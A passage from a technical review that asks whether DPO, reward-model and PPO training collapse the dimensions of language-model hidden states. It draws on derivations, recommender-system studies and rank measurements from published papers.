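The log-ratio is the wrong one, however. Their critic is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_c)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, but DPO divides by the reference model and not by the chosen-response model. An appendix bridges the gap with two assumptions. The first is that $\pi_c$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\alpha r}/Z$. The second is that the reward $r$ in this formula is the one implied by the model in training, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Together they give

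$$T=(1-\alpha\beta)\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log Z\right)$$

This is proportional to the DPO score, as the argument requires. But the second assumption makes the chosen-response model depend on $\pi_\theta$, so the target changes whenever the policy does. A more serious problem is that the factor in front is zero when $\alpha=1/\beta$, the value in DPO's own derivation. The chosen-response model is then identical to the policy, the critic is zero for every response, and the loss stays at $\ln 2$ regardless of the policy. For a larger $\alpha$ the factor changes sign, and training would favour the rejected response. The argument works only for $\alpha<1/\beta$, and DPO's derivation does not justify this restriction.

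The sampling scheme raises a more basic doubt. To estimate the mutual information between prompts and responses, the product draws must pair a prompt with a response to some other prompt. Lv and colleagues instead use the same prompt in both the joint and product draws. Before they mix in the rejected responses, the two therefore have the same distribution, and the mutual information is zero. Their objective is a lower bound on zero, which is consistent with $\log\sigma$ never being positive.

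They also derive the best possible critic, $\log(\pi_c/\bar\pi)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the mixture of chosen and rejected responses. This critic measures how easily one can tell chosen responses from the mixture, which depends only on the preference data and not on the policy. DPO makes the policy's log-ratio a better classifier of responses, which isn't the same as raising the mutual information between the policy and the preferred responses. These objections don't affect the one-negative identity because it doesn't rely on mutual information.

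The paper also concludes from its framework that RLHF can't create abilities the base model lacks, since reweighting can't raise a probability of zero. But a softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the argument doesn't rule out any new abilities in practice.

### What MIO changes

Lv and colleagues propose a replacement for DPO called mutual information optimization (MIO). Their reason is that the Donsker–Varadhan estimate has noisy gradients when negatives are few, so they switch to an estimator based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. The resulting loss is

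$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta g(y_w)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(-\beta g(y_w)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(-\beta g(y_l)\big)$$

The first term raises the probability of the chosen response, the second limits that increase, and the third lowers the probability of the rejected response. Each term contains only one response, so the loss depends on the absolute scores. With both scores at zero, the loss is 1.39. Raising or lowering both scores by 2 increases it to 2.25, whereas DPO's loss would not change.

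Under MIO, the chosen response also keeps its own training signal. Suppose its score is 0 and the score of the rejected response has already fallen to −6. Under DPO, the gradient on either score has size 0.0025, because the pair is already ranked correctly by a wide margin. Under MIO, the gradient on the chosen score still has size 0.25. It reaches zero when $\sigma(\beta g(y_w))=2/3$, and beyond that point it lowers the chosen score.

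When Lv and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose under MIO and fell under DPO. MIO scored highest on five of eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, but never by more than 0.14 percentage points. It beat DPO by more on some tasks, such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where MIO scored 40.16 percent and DPO scored 36.47 percent.

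MIO's loss is, term for term, the pairwise version of NCA, which Chen and colleagues had published a year earlier. Yet Lv and colleagues report that NCA scores 18.50 percent on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, against MIO's 24.83. If the formulas are the same, that gap must come from settings, implementation or chance, and it is far larger than any of MIO's winning margins.

Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that constraining absolute scores helps. They trained the larger Mixtral-8×7B on pairs of reasoning solutions and tested it on eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. These experiments measure probabilities and accuracy, so they don't show whether one loss preserves more dimensions than the other.

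### How the scores arise

An InfoNCE score on images compares two embeddings. The gradient moves one embedding toward or away from the other, so its direction depends on where other inputs lie. A preference loss instead compares two numbers, the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a reward model's score is the first coordinate of a two-dimensional hidden state, with the chosen response at (3, 5) and the rejected one at (1, 5). The margin between the scores is 2. Moving the rejected response to (1, −5) puts it much further from the chosen one, but the margin is still 2, so the loss does not change.

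*Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) combines preference and contrastive learning by applying DPO to contrastively trained image models, which score a label by the similarity between its embedding and the image's. If the similarity is a dot product, DPO pushes the image's embedding in the direction from the rejected label's embedding to the chosen label's, so the direction varies from pair to pair. Language models trained with DPO have no second embedding like the label's.

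Preference losses also have no term that pulls two views of one input together. Zhu and colleagues even reverse the role of the distorted view. They ask LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, the same question about a photo and a distorted copy, then use the first answer as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. During DPO, the model sees only the original photo with both answers, so the loss never compares the representations of the two views. After training on about 8,000 such pairs, the 7B model's score on the MM-Vet benchmark rose from 30.5 to 37.2.

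The source of the negatives probably matters most for collapse. In image training, the negatives are other images, so the loss spreads different images apart. In preference training, the rejected response answers the same prompt as the chosen one, and the loss doesn't keep different prompts apart. A reward model could therefore show class collapse with two classes, mapping every chosen response in the dataset to one point and every rejected response to another. If the points were far enough apart in the right direction, the loss would be close to zero, even though two points span only one dimension.

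Comparing responses across prompts would not fully solve this. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. They prove that, under some assumptions about how rewards vary, annotators make fewer mistakes on pairs that mix prompts, because the differences in quality tend to be larger. But a mixed pair still enters the loss as two scores, so it could separate prompts only along the direction that the reward model uses to compute those scores.

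Two further differences make collapse less likely. Preference training starts from a pretrained model that already distinguishes prompts, so collapse would require merging representations that are now separate. DPO also uses a frozen reference model, which may limit how far the trained model drifts, though I would not rely much on this effect.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the log-probabilities of both responses can drift away from the reference by the same amount without changing the loss. Most pairs also have a single label, and for such a pair the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Reward models are trained without a reference model.

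### The pressure on hidden states

The gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden state is the direction in which training pushes that state. For a reward model with a linear head, $r=w\cdot h$, the calculation is short. Let $p=\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct ranking, and let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

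$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h_w}=-(1-p)\,w,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h_l}=(1-p)\,w$$

The loss pushes every chosen response along $w$ and every rejected response in the opposite direction, and only the size of the push differs between pairs. If we stack the gradients for a whole dataset into a matrix, each row is a multiple of $w$, so the matrix has rank one.

Such a push can lower the effective rank without erasing any dimension. If half of the points in the evenly spread four-dimensional cloud from the first section move 2.8 units along $w$ and the other half move 2.8 units in the opposite direction, the spectrum becomes (9, 1, 1, 1). The three axes perpendicular to $w$ keep all their variance.

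The result is exact only for the head's input vector. In lower layers, the gradient passes through transformations that depend on the input, so its direction varies. The head also changes during training, in proportion to $(1-p)(h_w-h_l)$, so pairs whose hidden states are farther apart affect it more. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) studies this bias and proposes a normalization, NormBT, to correct it.

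The rank-one pattern does not hold for a nonlinear head. *OR Else* (2026) uses a small network with 512 hidden ReLU units as its reward head. Different inputs activate different units, so the gradients can span up to 512 dimensions. However, the paper kept the underlying language model frozen, so its hidden states could not have collapsed with any type of head.

For DPO, write $u_v$ for the row of the unembedding that belongs to token $v$. The log-probability of the observed token $y_t$ is its logit, $u_{y_t}\cdot h_t$, minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Differentiating gives

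$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\partial h_t}=u_{y_t}-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)\,u_v$$

This is the row of the observed token minus the average of all rows, weighted by the model's predictions. DPO multiplies this difference by $\beta(1-p)$, where $p$ is now computed from the DPO scores. It moves the hidden state in the direction of the difference for chosen responses and in the opposite direction for rejected ones.

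Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average row, weighted by probability, is (0.3, 0.1). The direction for each token is its row minus this average, which gives (0.7, −0.1) if the first token occurs and (−0.3, 0.9) if the second occurs. These two directions cover both dimensions. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so long and varied responses can push representations in many directions, although common tokens may dominate.

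With short answers, DPO can behave like a linear reward head. If every response is either "yes" or "no", both answers depend on the same hidden state, and the average unembedding rows in their gradients cancel. The gradient on that hidden state then always points along $u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}}$, or in the opposite direction when "no" is the chosen answer, so it has rank one again. The rank therefore depends on the variety of the responses as well as on the loss.

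Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show how the two kinds of score differ. They trained four small language models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with agreement as the chosen response and disagreement as the rejected one. Linear reward heads and DPO-style log-ratios both learned to rank the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward heads stayed 100 percent accurate, but the log-ratios fell to about 2 percent. The heads had apparently used a general direction for agreement, while the log-ratios depended on particular tokens. The paper's theory holds the hidden states fixed, so it can't predict their rank, but the experiments trained all parameters.

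### Shifts that the loss ignores

Adding a constant $c$ to both scores doesn't change the loss, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^c$, which cancels. The same is true of InfoNCE with any number of negatives. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as Chen and colleagues show for InfoNCA. The zero point of a reward model's scale is therefore arbitrary, as *OR Else* notes. For the same reason, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) says that the DPO loss "does not directly constrain" absolute likelihoods.

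Asadi and colleagues give an example with $\beta=1$ in which the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one. If the target is a preference of 10 to 1, the loss is at its minimum whenever the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper misprints the last number as 0.0002.) The second pair is the first divided by 400, so both scores are about 6 lower, but the loss is the same.

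The same invariance applies to the hidden states of a linear reward model. Adding the same vector to every hidden state changes all scores equally, so the loss doesn't change. Under DPO, the shift cancels only partially because it changes the log-probabilities of different tokens by different amounts, but Li, Javanmardi and colleagues find that the loss barely penalizes it.

### Predictions for preference training

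These derivations lead to several predictions, none of which follows with certainty, because real networks share weights across all inputs. The first is that collapse through strong augmentation has no direct counterpart. In the single-layer model of Jing and colleagues, differences between views shrink the weights. The equivalent reward model is $h=Mx$ with a linear head, and its weights change at the rate

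$$\dot M=(1-p)\,w\,(x_w-x_l)^\top$$

Here $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the inputs for the chosen and rejected responses. The update changes the output only along $w$. Weight decay could still shrink the output in the perpendicular directions, because the loss offsets the decay for only some of the weights.

Reward models with linear heads should also be more exposed than DPO policies.

| Set-up | Pressure on the last hidden state | Predicted effect |
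|---|---|---|
| Reward model, linear head | One direction | One direction dominates and effective rank falls |
| Reward model, nonlinear head | Several directions | A smaller fall |
| DPO, the same two one-word answers throughout | One direction | Similar to a linear head |
| DPO, long and varied responses | Many directions | Little or no fall from this cause |

More negatives should help less than they do for images. With several responses per prompt, the gradient on each score is the model's softmax probability for that response minus its target probability. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) derives a version of this for sets of chosen and rejected responses, and losses that rank a whole list use similar softmaxes. A linear reward head still turns each of these gradients into a multiple of $w$, so the rank stays at one. For a language model, extra responses add tokens and probably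 directions, but they all answer the same prompt and don't spread prompts apart. Chen and colleagues found that going from two to four responses raised InfoNCA's and NCA's average benchmark score from 81.9 to 83.5, but they did not measure rank.

Deep networks tend to strengthen directions that are already strong, and this tendency could carry over to preference training because it doesn't depend on views or negatives. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found it in a small linear model trained with ordinary cross-entropy, where each singular value grew in proportion to its size. Effective rank rose and then fell, but it fell only if some tokens were more frequent than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. Language models meet both conditions. But preference training is short and the pretrained spectrum is already uneven, so the additional effect may be small.

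The contrastive analogy can also support the opposite prediction. Li, Agrawal and colleagues cite the one-negative identity to explain why effective rank rose during DPO. They argue that contrastive networks gain dimensions as they learn to separate positives from negatives. The same formula is compatible with both a rise and a fall in rank, so only measurements can show which occurs.

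## Where have pairwise and reward-based losses been seen to lose dimensions?

The clearest measurements of lost dimensions under a pairwise loss come from recommender systems. No one appears to have published a measurement of rank for reward models, and the available evidence covers only the lengths of hidden states and the distances between them. The evidence on PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in classic RLHF, comes from agents that play video games or control simulated robots.

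### Recommender systems

A recommender learns an embedding for every user and every item, and it scores a match by their dot product. The training data are usually clicks or purchases. Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR) takes a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user chose and an item $j$ that the user did not choose, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{BPR}=-\sum\ln\sigma\big(e_u\cdot e_i-e_u\cdot e_j\big)$$

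This is the Bradley–Terry loss with dot products as scores. The labels are weaker than in preference data because the user may never have seen item $j$.

A recommender's gradients also differ from a reward model's. Training moves $e_i$ along $e_u$ and $e_j$ in the opposite direction, so a recommender resembles a reward model with a separate linear head for each user. The item gradients point in as many directions as the user embeddings do, unlike the rank-one gradient of a single reward head, but recommenders still lose dimensions.

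Chen, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Dimensional Collapse of Representations in Collaborative Filtering*, computed the covariance spectra of embeddings trained on a movie dataset and a dataset of Amazon beauty products. All their models were built on LightGCN, which repeatedly averages each user's embedding with those of the user's items, and each item's with those of its users. With BPR as the only loss, about 10 of the 128 singular values were above zero. The researchers rescaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so some of the "zeros" may only be very small compared with the largest value.

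Adding InfoNCE terms reduced the collapse. A method called SGL makes two distorted copies of the user–item graph, for example by deleting some links, and trains each user's two embeddings to match each other and differ from those of other users. It does the same for items. The table gives the results on the movie data, where Recall@10 is the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top ten recommendations.

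| Method | Training objective | Recall@10, 128 dimensions | Recall@10, 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | BPR | 0.1283 | 0.1306 |
| SGL | BPR plus InfoNCE | 0.1730 | 0.1732 |
| DirectAU | Matching pairs close, all others evenly spread | 0.2023 | 0.2026 |
| nCL | Matching pairs close, embeddings fill more volume | 0.2314 | 0.2209 |

Halving the number of dimensions did not hurt LightGCN's performance, which is consistent with the model using only about ten of them. The benefit of InfoNCE also fits the argument that the source of the negatives matters. BPR never compares two users, just as DPO never compares two prompts, whereas the added InfoNCE terms push different users apart directly. However, SGL changes the training data as well as the loss, so its higher recall may not come from the extra dimensions alone.

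### Pulling together and pushing apart

In *Balancing Embedding Spectrum for Recommendation*, Peng, Sugiyama and colleagues (2024) tracked the effective rank of 64-dimensional embeddings during training on Yelp reviews. The rank was close to 64 before training and fell steadily when they trained only on chosen items, with no negatives.

They explain the fall with a simplified update. Stack all user and item embeddings into a matrix $H$, and let $A$ be a matrix that links each user to the items the user chose, scaled so that its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. If the strength of the pull stays constant, each step with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

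$$H\leftarrow(I+\alpha A)\,H$$

A component of the embeddings along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ grows by a factor of $1+\alpha\lambda$ per step. With $\alpha=0.1$, the component with $\lambda=1$ grows about 14,000-fold in 100 steps, while one with $\lambda=0.5$ grows only about 130-fold. The strongest component eventually becomes so much larger than the rest that all embeddings lie on one line through the origin. In real training the pull weakens as the model fits the pairs, which is why the effective rank stopped falling before it reached 1.

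Negatives subtract a second matrix, $\bar A$, which links users to items they did not choose:

$$H\leftarrow\big(I+\alpha(A-\bar A)\big)H$$

Most users have not chosen most items, so $\bar A$ links nearly every user to nearly every item. Its strongest direction is roughly the one shared by all users and items, and subtracting $\bar A$ suppresses that direction. With BPR, the effective rank fell sharply at the start of training and then rose again, but it levelled off well below 64.

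Peng and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery to fading gradients. Under BPR, the pull and the push are both multiplied by the same factor, one minus the probability of the correct ranking, so both fade once the chosen item ranks clearly above the other. Binary cross-entropy scores each user–item pair separately, so the push can continue after the pull fades. The effective rank recovered faster with this loss. DPO's two gradients also share one factor, whereas MIO gives each response its own factor.

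Negatives alone do not prevent the loss of dimensions. When Peng and colleagues trained only on items that users had not chosen, the effective rank also fell, and it fell faster with more negatives per step. The dimensions stay in use when the pull toward chosen items balances the push away from unchosen ones.

The effective rank in these curves is computed from the raw embedding matrix, without subtracting the mean. This is a weakness, because a shift of all embeddings in a common direction would also lower the effective rank, and may account for part of the initial drop. Such a shift can't fully explain the collapse in recommenders, because Chen, Lai and colleagues subtracted the mean and still found collapsed spectra.

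Using more dimensions did not always improve recommendations. Peng and colleagues built DirectSpec, which drops the negatives and instead shrinks the largest singular values at every step. They compared it with BPR on nDCG@10, a score that rewards correct recommendations near the top of the list. Without graph averaging, DirectSpec scored higher than BPR on Yelp (0.0689 versus 0.0487) but lower on Gowalla, a set of location check-ins (0.1133 versus 0.1164). When they varied the strength of the shrinking, accuracy peaked at an effective rank of 62.9 and declined as the rank approached 64. A refined version, which pushes hardest on the most similar embeddings, beat BPR on all three datasets.

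### Rank loss from the architecture

Larger recommenders can lose rank for reasons unrelated to a pairwise loss. In *Expand More, Shrink Less*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether a user will click on an item, a task that needs no pairs. In two older designs, what they call effective rank fell from layer to layer. In RankMixer, a newer design meant for scaling up, layers that mix information between vectors and the feed-forward layers after them alternately raised and lowered it.

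They measure effective rank as the stable rank of the 15 or 16 vectors the model uses to represent a single example. This doesn't show how spread out different users or items are, because a model can have a low rank within each example and a high rank across examples.

They also prove that a feed-forward layer with random weights can lower this rank, so part of the drop in rank would not depend on training. For instance, if all input vectors lie on one line, a layer with ReLU units returns vectors that span at most two dimensions. The proof covers functions like ReLU, but RankMixer uses GELU, a smoother function, so the proof applies only approximately. Their redesigned model replaces both kinds of layer and keeps a higher rank. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a clicked example above an unclicked one, rose from 0.8138 to 0.8148 on the advertising dataset Criteo.

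Language models also alternate feed-forward layers with layers that mix information between positions. A low rank in a preference-trained model is therefore only weak evidence that the preference loss removed dimensions, unless the same layer had a higher rank before preference training.

### How far the comparison carries

A Bradley–Terry loss can leave most of a recommender's embedding dimensions nearly unused, but recommenders differ from language models in ways that make collapse more likely. Their embeddings start from random values instead of a pretrained model, so training has to build up every useful direction. The embeddings are also small, with 64 or 128 dimensions instead of a few thousand, and each is its own set of parameters, which training adjusts directly instead of through a shared network.

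Averaging the embeddings of neighbours in a graph makes them more alike, even without a loss function. Peng and colleagues found that effective rank fell faster in LightGCN, which uses this averaging, than in plain matrix factorization, which has no graph. Plain matrix factorization still lost rank under BPR, so averaging worsens the collapse but isn't its only cause. The strongest published case, with about 10 of 128 dimensions in use, does include graph averaging.

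### Reward models and the distance between responses

Reward models are more relevant to the question because they are language models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. *When Distance Distracts*, by Xie, Bai and colleagues, examines how strongly each preference pair changes such a model. The gradient on a linear head $w$ has size $(1-p)\,\|h_w-h_l\|$, which is the prediction error times the distance between the hidden states of the two responses. Suppose $p$, the probability the model gives to the correct ranking, is 0.4 for two pairs with distances of 2 and 20. The gradients have sizes 1.2 and 12, although the model is equally wrong about both pairs.

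Something similar happens in the rest of the network. The loss pushes the two hidden states in opposite directions along $w$, with a strength that doesn't depend on the distance between them. But the network computes both with the same weights, so if the two responses are nearly identical, a change in the weights that raises one score raises the other almost as much, and the two pushes nearly cancel. For these weights, Xie and colleagues prove only that the gradient has an upper limit that grows with the distance. In their measurements, though, the gradient of the whole model itself rose steadily with distance among pairs with almost the same difference in reward.

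The problem is worst for pairs whose responses differ only slightly. In RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning category had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Many of its pairs contrast a correct solution with a nearly identical one that contains a single error.

The proposed remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by that pair's distance. If the average is 10, the two pairs in the example get weights of 5 and 0.5, and both gradients on the head become 6. NormBT uses a running average because the scale of the hidden states drifts during training. Xie and colleagues tested the method with two small models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. The numbers are RewardBench accuracies in percent.

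| Model and training data | Average, Bradley–Terry | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, Bradley–Terry | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

The largest gains are in the reasoning category, as the explanation predicts. But without the running average, the first model's average accuracy fell to 67.8 percent, well below its accuracy with the ordinary loss. The overall size of the updates therefore matters, as well as the balance between pairs.

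The distance effect could contribute to a loss of dimensions, because directions that matter only for telling subtle pairs apart would receive little training. But the average distance between responses doesn't determine rank, since two reward models can have the same average distance even if the differences lie along one axis in the first and a thousand in the second.

### The spread of hidden-state lengths

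Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked at the lengths of hidden states instead. They report that Bradley–Terry training makes these lengths vary excessively, and that this is the main reason reward models overfit, gaining accuracy on familiar data while losing it on unfamiliar data. To test this, they varied the prompts and the sources of responses separately. One test set shared both with the training data, one had only new prompts, one had only responses from other language models, and one had both new prompts and responses from other models.

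We would expect a loss that keeps rewarding larger margins to produce a spread in lengths, because with a linear head, doubling a hidden state doubles its reward. Whether the effective rank falls depends on how the extra length is distributed across directions. If we triple the length of a random half of the vectors in the evenly spread four-dimensional cloud from before, the lengths vary a great deal, but the variance is still equal on all four axes and the effective rank is still 4. If the vectors lengthen only along $w$, one axis dominates and the effective rank falls. The finding is compatible with both cases.

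Hong and colleagues control the spread by penalizing batches whose rewards don't add up to zero. A single reward of 50 among rewards near zero makes the sum, and so the penalty, large, although 50 and −50 would cancel. The penalty also sets the overall level of the rewards, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss.

The reported gains with 8-billion-parameter reward models were more than 5 percent on complex preference tasks. A language model trained against such a reward model won 7 percent more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat answers, and its answers were 40 percent shorter. Xie and colleagues tried the same penalty on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and found no benefit. The average was 72.23 percent with the penalty and 72.25 percent with the ordinary loss. The benefit may depend on the model, the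 data or the tuning.

### Keeping the hidden states useful for text

Reward training could also damage hidden states because it discards the unembedding and attaches a new head with random weights. Early in training, the gradients that reach the network pass through this arbitrary head. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore kept the unembedding next to the new head and trained both on the same hidden states:

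$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{BT}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The second term is a text-generation loss. The three losses tested were DPO, DPO without a reference model, and a version of SFT that raises the probability of the chosen response. SFT took the least compute and gave the most stable results.

With Gemma 2B and 400,000 training pairs, the SFT version raised accuracy only from 72.1 to 73.2 percent on data like the training set, but from 73.4 to 79.8 percent on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with different prompts and responses. With a tenth of the data, the gains were 2.7 and 8.4 points, respectively.

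The regularized reward models also performed better when used to optimize responses. Yang and colleagues sampled up to 405 responses per prompt, picked the one the reward model scored highest, and scored that response with a "gold" reward model trained on far more data. With a 7B base model, the average gold score rose by about 1.5 using the regularized reward model and by about 0.5 using the ordinary one. When they trained a language model with PPO against the ordinary reward models, the gold score soon began to fall while the reward model's own score kept rising.

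To reduce a text-generation loss, a model has to distinguish thousands of tokens, so this loss plausibly keeps many directions of the hidden state in use. That would explain why the largest gains came on unfamiliar data. The gains could also have other explanations, such as the extra loss giving the network more to learn from each pair. Preserving the original dimensions isn't enough for high accuracy. When Yang and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a nonlinear head, the hidden states kept all their dimensions, but accuracy was only 63.8 percent on familiar data and 66.4 percent on HHH-Alignment.

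All the evidence on reward models is indirect. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the centred spectrum of one model's last hidden states on the same responses before and after Bradley–Terry training, and check whether the variance grew along $w$ or shrank along the other axes.

### PPO agents

Classic RLHF uses the trained reward model to improve a language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the current policy produces a batch of actions, a second network called the critic helps estimate how much better or worse than expected each action was, and training makes several passes over the batch to raise the probabilities of the better actions. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one moves beyond a set limit, often 20 percent from 1, in the direction training pushes it, that action contributes no further gradient. This clipping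 is meant to keep the new policy in a trust region, where it is close enough to the old policy for the batch to still be informative.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. They ran each robot task with two kinds of network unit and used five random seeds per setting. They measured feature rank as the number of axes needed to capture 99 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer.

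The policy's feature rank declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot variants. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. The rank declined sooner with more passes over each batch, but it also declined with few passes when training ran long enough. In every task, the inputs to the units of the last hidden layer grew steadily larger before the rank fell.

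At the end of this process, nearly all units in the layer were inactive for every input. The policy then represented every game state identically, a complete collapse, and chose among its actions almost at random. Collapsed representations can thus occur with very random outputs. Low output diversity in a language model is nearly the opposite problem, because the answers to a prompt are too predictable.

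Clipping failed to prevent the collapse because it is applied to each state separately. Moalla and colleagues show this with a representation that has only one dimension left. Suppose its value is 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$, and the policy starts by giving two actions equal probability in both states. The first action is better in both, and the clipping limit is 1.2 times its starting probability, or 60 percent. State $y$ reaches the limit first and stops contributing to the updates. But updates for $x$ continue, and they also move $y$ because both probabilities depend on the same number. By the time $x$ reaches 60 percent, $y$ is at 69 percent. When the representation uses many dimensions, updates for different states interfere less.

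In the actual runs, the ratios exceeded the limit most when the rank was very low, typically in single digits. At higher ranks, the rank and the size of the excess were not significantly correlated, so a moderate decline in rank did not indicate a problem with the trust region.

An intervention provides some evidence that the representation helps cause the failure. Adding a penalty on changes in the last hidden layer between the old and new policies raised the rank, kept the ratios closer to their limits and eliminated the performance collapse in two Atari games, Phoenix and NameThisGame. The penalty also slows the policy's change in general, so the effect may not come from rank alone. Letting the policy and the critic share their hidden layers removed both the highest and the lowest ranks in the same two games, yet still made poor outcomes rarer. A moderately low rank can apparently be harmless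 or even useful.

Moalla and colleagues' results don't establish that PPO causes the same collapse in RLHF, because they did not test transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their networks were small and had no normalization layers, which rescale activations and could limit the growth that preceded the collapse. Their agents also started from random weights and encountered new kinds of game states as they improved, whereas a language model in RLHF starts from pretrained weights and usually keeps the same set of prompts. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured a fall in effective rank during RLVR, which is a closer precedent, but RLVR uses a different reward and the fall was far from a complete collapse.

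## Does the effective rank of a language model fall under DPO?

Effective rank rose under DPO in the best direct measurement so far, but that measurement covers only one model with 8 billion parameters, and others may behave differently. A second paper reports that DPO concentrates the spectrum in the last layers, but its formula contradicts its interpretation. Researchers who compared weights instead of hidden states found almost the same singular values before and after post-training. This doesn't rule out a collapse, because hidden states can lose dimensions while the weights keep theirs.

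### Effective rank at each training stage

Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B, through SFT, DPO and RLVR. At checkpoints from every stage, they computed RankMe from the last layer's hidden states at the last token of each input. RankMe rose steadily during SFT, kept rising during DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. They also measured how fast the eigenvalues decay from the largest to the smallest. The decay became slower during SFT and DPO and faster during RLVR, which agrees with the changes in rank.

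The paper's pretraining measurements used passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. If the post-training measurements used the same kind of input, they show how the model represents ordinary web pages. The effective rank on the prompts used for DPO could have changed differently.

The rise in effective rank is consistent with the gradient of the DPO loss, which pushes hidden states in many directions when responses are long and varied. It counts against the simplest version of the collapse hypothesis, that a contrastive loss alone makes a network lose dimensions.

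Li and colleagues attribute the rise in effective rank to DPO's resemblance to contrastive learning, but the rank also rose during SFT, which has no rejected responses. A simpler explanation would be that the model develops features for the new kinds of text it is trained on in both stages. The analogy to contrastive learning is weaker still because Tülu started from a pretrained model, while the image networks still had nearly every dimension to learn.

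A fairly small experiment could test the analogy. Researchers could train one copy of an SFT model with DPO and another with more SFT on the chosen responses from the same pairs. If the rank rose equally in both, the rejected responses would not be the cause of the increase.

A higher effective rank doesn't in itself make a model better. Li and colleagues found that effective rank in the Pythia and OLMo 2 models dropped quickly at the start of pretraining, then grew two- to threefold, and later dropped again. The Pythia models made most of their progress on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, during that second drop.

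In another experiment, Li and colleagues took checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and another on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank, but the Anthropic-data copy's win rate against the AlpacaFarm copy fell from 14 to 9 percent. Longer pretraining changes much more than the rank, so this doesn't show that the higher rank caused the drop.

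### RLVR and rare solutions

The fall in rank during RLVR came with a change in how the model solved problems. Li and colleagues tested it on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, and reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. They sampled $N=512$ answers per problem, counted the correct ones, $c$, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

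averaged over the problems. If 4 of the 512 answers to a problem are correct, pass@16 is only 12 percent, but pass@256 is 94 percent. A high $k$ therefore gives a model credit for solutions that it finds very rarely.

After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model beat the DPO checkpoint at pass@16. But at pass@256, both the DPO checkpoint and intermediate RLVR checkpoints did better than the final model. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions.

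The two changes could also have a common cause. RLVR reinforces approaches that already produce correct answers fairly often, which leaves less probability for unusual ones. This would lower pass@256 even if the hidden states kept all their dimensions. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. To separate the explanations, someone would have to change the rank directly, for example with a penalty on the spectrum during RLVR, and see whether pass@256 changes.

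### A claim of concentration in the last layers

Das, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *SPINAL*, argue that DPO acts mainly on about the last ten layers and concentrates the variance of their hidden states in fewer directions. For each layer, they collect hidden states for a batch of 64 prompts, subtract the mean and compute the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ They leave out roughly the largest tenth and fit a power law to the rest:

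$$\sigma_k\approx C\,k^{-1/\alpha}$$

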